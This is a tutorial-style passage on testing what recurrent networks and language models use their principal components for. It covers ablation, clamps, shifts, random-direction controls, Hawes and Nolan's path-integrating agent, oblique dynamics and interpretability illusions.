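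Removing the variation along an axis keeps the average projection, whereas setting the whole projection $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{h}$ to zero removes the average too. In the two-unit network, removing the variation along the second component moves each state by 0.1, but zeroing the projection moves it by 0.4 or 0.6, because the average state is far from zero along that axis. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, notes that some coordinates of language models hold huge, nearly constant values. Setting them to zero destroys the model's performance, while removing only their variation does no harm.

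The second test keeps the first $k$ components and removes all the others:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \bar{\mathbf{h}} + A_kA_k^\top(\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}})$$

Removing the activity outside $k$ components while the network runs tests whether those components are enough to do the task. This is stricter than decoding from $k$ scores of an unaltered recording, because the removed activity can no longer feed back into the remaining components.

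A clamp holds the score at a value other than the average, and the experimenter checks whether the network behaves as it normally does at that value. A shift adds a known amount to the score once and then lets the network run freely. This can show how far the response moves for a given change in the score.

If a component was fitted to an LSTM's cell state, the experimenter should change the cell state and then recompute the hidden state from it, so that the change also reaches the output layers.

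### The prediction for a time axis

Suppose a network must respond 60 steps after a start signal, and its score rises by 0.05 per step. At step 20, the experimenter adds 0.5 to the score, as much as it normally gains in ten steps. If the network times its response by this score, it should respond about ten steps early, around step 50.

| Role of the score | Response after the shift |
|---|---|
| The network responds when the score reaches 3 | Step 50 |
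| The network responds when the average of this score and a second, equal one reaches 3 | Step 55 |
| The score follows a clock elsewhere in the activity | Step 60 |
| The shift only disturbs the network | At no predictable time |

Repeating the test with shifts from -10 to +10 steps makes passing by chance much less likely. The response should come one step earlier for each step added and one step later for each step subtracted. Holding the score at its step-20 value for 15 steps and then releasing it should delay the response by 15 steps.

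Applying the same shift at other interval lengths tests whether the score counts steps or tracks the fraction of the interval completed, as it would if the network followed the same path at different speeds. In a 60-step interval, a shift equal to the change in score over ten steps is a sixth of the way along that path. In a 120-step interval, the same shift should make the response come 20 steps earlier if the score tracks the fraction completed, but ten steps earlier if it counts steps.

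The shift has to match the state's path at the moment the experimenter applies it. If the score rises unevenly, a ten-step shift applied at step 20 should equal the difference between the score's usual values at steps 20 and 30, not ten times its average slope. If the state moves round a ring, the experimenter has to rotate two scores together. Time may also be spread over several components, in which case changing one score won't move the state all the way to where it would be ten steps later.

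Replacing the whole state at step 20 with the state from step 30 gives a reference for judging the effect of shifting a single score. If the input is constant and there is no noise, the network must then respond exactly ten steps early, because its whole state is ten steps ahead. If shifting one score makes the response six steps earlier, the other components account for roughly the remaining four.

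Deverett and colleagues' interval-reproducing agent would allow an especially precise test, though they don't report one. Its score rose until the Set cue and fell afterwards. If the score is a counter, raising it before Set by the amount it normally rises in ten frames should make the agent respond ten frames late, because it would have measured a longer interval. Lowering it by the same amount after Set should make the agent respond ten frames early.

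### Controls for size and range

Almost any change to a hidden state will disrupt a network if it is large enough, so the experimenter also needs to move the state by the same distance, at the same steps, along random directions. Just removing the component along a random direction is too weak a control. In a network of 128 units, a random direction holds about 1/128 of the variance on average, so removing a component with 60% of the variance moves the state about nine times as far. The test is harder if the random directions are drawn from within the space of the leading components, at right angles to the axis under test, as with the random planes used to judge rotations.

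The altered states should stay within the range that the network normally visits, which can be checked by measuring the distance from each altered state to the nearest recorded one. Checking each score separately isn't enough. If the path is a parabola, setting the first score to its end-of-trial value while leaving the second at its mid-trial value puts the state far from the curve, even though each score is within its usual range. Individual units should also be checked, because a clamp can, for example, make a ReLU unit's activity negative, which can't normally happen.

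### Clamping an agent that tracks its location

The most complete published set of these tests is about location. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents to run along a simulated track 200 units long and stop in a reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step, an agent chose to stop or go, and going moved it forward at a random speed. One input gave the agent its speed, and on half the trials another marked the reward zone. On the other trials, the agent had to work out its location by adding up its speeds, which is called path integration.

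They trained 162 agents, using three random seeds for each of 54 combinations of settings, and 92 learned the task. The main results come from one agent with 512 ReLU units, though the clamps had similar effects across the 92. This agent still stopped in about the right place when the speeds were halved or doubled. If it had been timing its stop, halving the speeds would have made it stop about half as far along the track.

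The first two components traced a loop that followed the agent's location. Hawes and Nolan then removed components from the running network, with these results:

| Components kept | Result |
|---|---|
| First 4 | Tracks location with slightly worse decoding, but earns less reward |
| First 15 | Earns over 99% of rewards, with or without the cue |
| More than 35 | Needed to earn over 99% at speeds not used in training |

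So the number of dimensions the agent uses depends on the task. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, warn about the same problem in transformers. They used dimensionality reduction and clustering to simplify models trained on nested brackets and code completion, and the simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones. The simplified version sometimes failed where the original generalised, and sometimes generalised better. Researchers should therefore test a truncated timing network that does well on the training intervals on new intervals too, and compare its responses there with the full network's, including the full network's mistakes.

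Removing components one at a time showed that the agent needed components 1, 2 and 4 both to perform the task and to keep its location decodable. Component 3 carried speed and mattered only when the speeds differed from those in training, probably because holding it at its average does little harm when speeds stay near average. Removing component 5 made the simulation fail, so its role is unknown.

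Component 6 held only 4.1% of the variance, yet removing it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. Location remained decodable, so the agent apparently still tracked where it was but could no longer use this to stop correctly. The states stayed on their usual loop, and individual units stayed within their usual range of activity. By comparison, when Hawes and Nolan increased all the recurrent weights by 10%, reward fell to 12.8% and the activity moved far outside the loop. Removing component 6 therefore probably did not impair performance by pushing the network into unfamiliar states. Changing the activity by the same amount along random directions would have better tested whether component 6 was special.

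The strongest evidence comes from clamping the first two components at values taken from 100 locations around the loop. The agent never stopped anywhere on the track when the values came from locations far from the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere when they came from just before or inside the zone. Even when the cue was available, it triggered a stop only if the clamped location was near the reward zone. The clamps show that the agent acts on these components, whereas a decoder could have shown only that they contain information about location.

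### What the weaker connectivity modes do

Hawes and Nolan also asked which connections produce these dynamics. They used singular value decomposition to write the recurrent weights as a sum:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\mathbf{u}_k\mathbf{v}_k^\top$$

Each term is a connectivity mode, which responds to activity along $\mathbf{v}_k$ and adds activity along $\mathbf{u}_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The first two modes were on average about five times as strong as the rest. Their output directions closely matched the first two principal components, even though the modes describe the weights and principal components describe the activity.

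A network rebuilt from only five modes still earned more than 75% of the rewards at the usual speeds, but it often stopped again after the reward zone. The network needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99% of the rewards and more than 128 to handle new speeds. The weak modes therefore contributed to performance, even though the leading modes produced most of the visible activity.

Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step. The location signal in the first two modes was then slightly wrong, by an amount that depended on the speed and the location, but the full network corrected it on the next step. When they cut the network to two modes just before the correcting step, the error remained. Four modes reduced the error, but more than 224 modes were needed to match the full network.

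They then removed connections between modes and tested the agent at half speed. Removing the feedback from either of the first two modes to itself reduced reward on uncued trials to zero. So did removing the inputs from the weaker modes to either of these two, although each input was weak. Removing the inputs to the weaker modes left reward above 99%. The first two modes therefore store the location, and many small signals from the weaker modes keep it accurate.

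An agent trained on a two-dimensional maze gave similar results. With 64 modes, it earned as much reward as with the full network, but it took less efficient routes and its location was harder to decode.

These findings are about location and may not all apply to time. The method does apply, as does the lesson that a component with little variance can be essential. A clock may not need so many weak modes, because it adds the same amount at every step and has no changes in speed to correct for, although a network that adjusts its pace to different intervals might need similar corrections. Hawes and Nolan's clamps show that the location signal controls whether the agent stops. They aren't equivalent to the ten-step test, because they held the scores at fixed values instead of moving them forward by a set distance.

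### When the directions with most variance matter least

In some networks, the leading components have almost no influence on the output. Quemy measured this in six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions held 90% of the variance. He moved the state by 5% of its typical length in various directions and measured how much the predictions for the next word changed:

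| Direction of the change | Average change in predictions (nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight directions with the most variance | 0.12 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
| Eight directions to which the predictions are most sensitive | 6.0 |

The result doesn't depend on the size of the shift, because removing all the variation along the top two directions, while keeping the mean, also left the predictions essentially intact. The shift test alone could understate the importance of a high-variance direction, since a shift of fixed length is small compared with the normal variation along it.

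This mismatch did not appear in every model. GPT-2 medium showed the same concentration of variance, but in the final layers of Pythia and the Qwen models the variance was spread over many more directions, although a middle layer of the Qwen models had nearly all its variance on one direction. When Quemy kept only 32 dimensions of Pythia's final state, choosing them by variance gave a perplexity of 276, and choosing them by their effect on the output gave 285. For one Qwen model, the figures were 183 and 189. In these final layers, variance was about as good a guide as effect on the output. This evidence comes from compression, as Quemy reports the steering comparison only for GPT-2 small.

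Recurrent networks can separate variance from output in a similar way. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, explain how by writing the output as

$$z = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^\top\mathbf{x} = \rho\,|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}|\,|\mathbf{x}|$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the state, $z$ is now the output and $\rho$ measures how well the state lines up with the output weights. Suppose the output must be 1 and the state has length 10. Output weights of length 0.2 then require $\rho = 0.5$, so the main activity has to point partly along them. Output weights of length 10 require only $\rho = 0.01$, and the main activity must be almost at right angles to them or the output would be far too large. Schuessler and colleagues call the first kind of network aligned and the second oblique.

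Schuessler and colleagues trained one aligned and one oblique network to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. The first two components of the aligned network's activity reconstructed the output with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but the same reconstruction from the oblique network had an $R^2$ of 0.005. A good reconstruction from the oblique network took eight components, although five held 90% of the variance. On its first two components, the oblique network's state rotated in the same direction whether the output was clockwise or anticlockwise. Across five tasks, large initial output weights led to oblique networks, and Schuessler and colleagues point out that the default settings of standard software make these weights large.

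Shifting the state shows that the leading components matter even in an oblique network. A single shift along the first component changed the phase of the output in both networks, leaving the rotation ahead of or behind schedule for the rest of the run. A shift of the same size along the output weights had a lasting effect only in the aligned network. In the oblique network, it caused a much larger immediate jump, which then died away.

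In a timing experiment, the immediate change in the output is therefore a poor measure of a component's role. The experimenter has to let the network keep running and see whether the response comes earlier. The final layer of a language model is different because its state goes only to the output, so activity that the output weights ignore cannot affect that prediction. Quemy found that in a middle layer of GPT-2 small, whose state later layers still process, variance was a better guide than direct influence on the output.

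A pattern of activity can also be important when it matches the task only weakly. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, studied a network that controlled a robotic arm. The plane in which its activity rotated explained little variance ($R^2$ below 0.15), but cutting the output connections of the units that drove the rotation increased reaching errors more than cutting random ones. This is weaker evidence than a clamp would provide, because those units also carried other activity.

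### Interventions that activate dormant pathways

A successful intervention can still be misleading. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how changing the activity along a direction can produce the predicted behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use. They use the formula above to replace scores, taking $z^*$ from a run on another input.

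Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is dormant: it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't. Only unit 3 passes the input on. The table shows the results of running the network on an input of 1 with part of its hidden state replaced by the corresponding part from a run on an input of 5.

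| Part replaced | New state | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |

Replacing the score on (1, 1, 0) works as well as replacing unit 3, although neither unit 1 nor unit 2 normally passes information to the output. The variation in unit 1 sets the size of the change, and the resulting change in unit 2 affects the output. Checking whether the altered activity stays within its normal range would expose the problem here, because unit 2 is never 2 in an unaltered run.

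Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used distributed alignment search, the method behind the counting swaps, to train a direction in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. Replacing the score on this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but replacing the whole layer's activity slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. At another site, where the model was known to pass the relevant information, the same removal only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%.

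Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations people would consider good. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The first objection has some merit, since Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the axes in the three-unit network would make the illusory direction look like the real one. The labels therefore depend partly on which units count as basic. But the practical problem remains that a direction can produce the right behaviour from states the network never enters.

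Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how to measure the problem without settling what counts as an illusion. They prove that for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of replacing the whole state. In the linear three-unit network this is exact, since 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards larger effects tends to find such parts. Just before the output, directions trained in the usual way had larger effects than the whole state on almost all tasks. Training them to match the effect of the whole input instead removed most of the excess.

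Principal components are less exposed to this problem because PCA chooses them without reference to the output. In the three-unit network, the only component with any variance is (1, 0, 1), scaled to length 1, and it gives the dormant unit no weight. The risk returns if the experimenter tries many components or combinations and keeps whichever moves the response most. The whole-state replacement described earlier then provides a limit to compare against. Suppose replacing the whole state makes the response ten steps early, but moving a score forward by ten steps' worth makes it 14 steps early. Either the rest of the state normally counteracts part of the score's effect, or the shift has put the network in a state it wouldn't otherwise reach, so the larger effect isn't stronger evidence for a clock.
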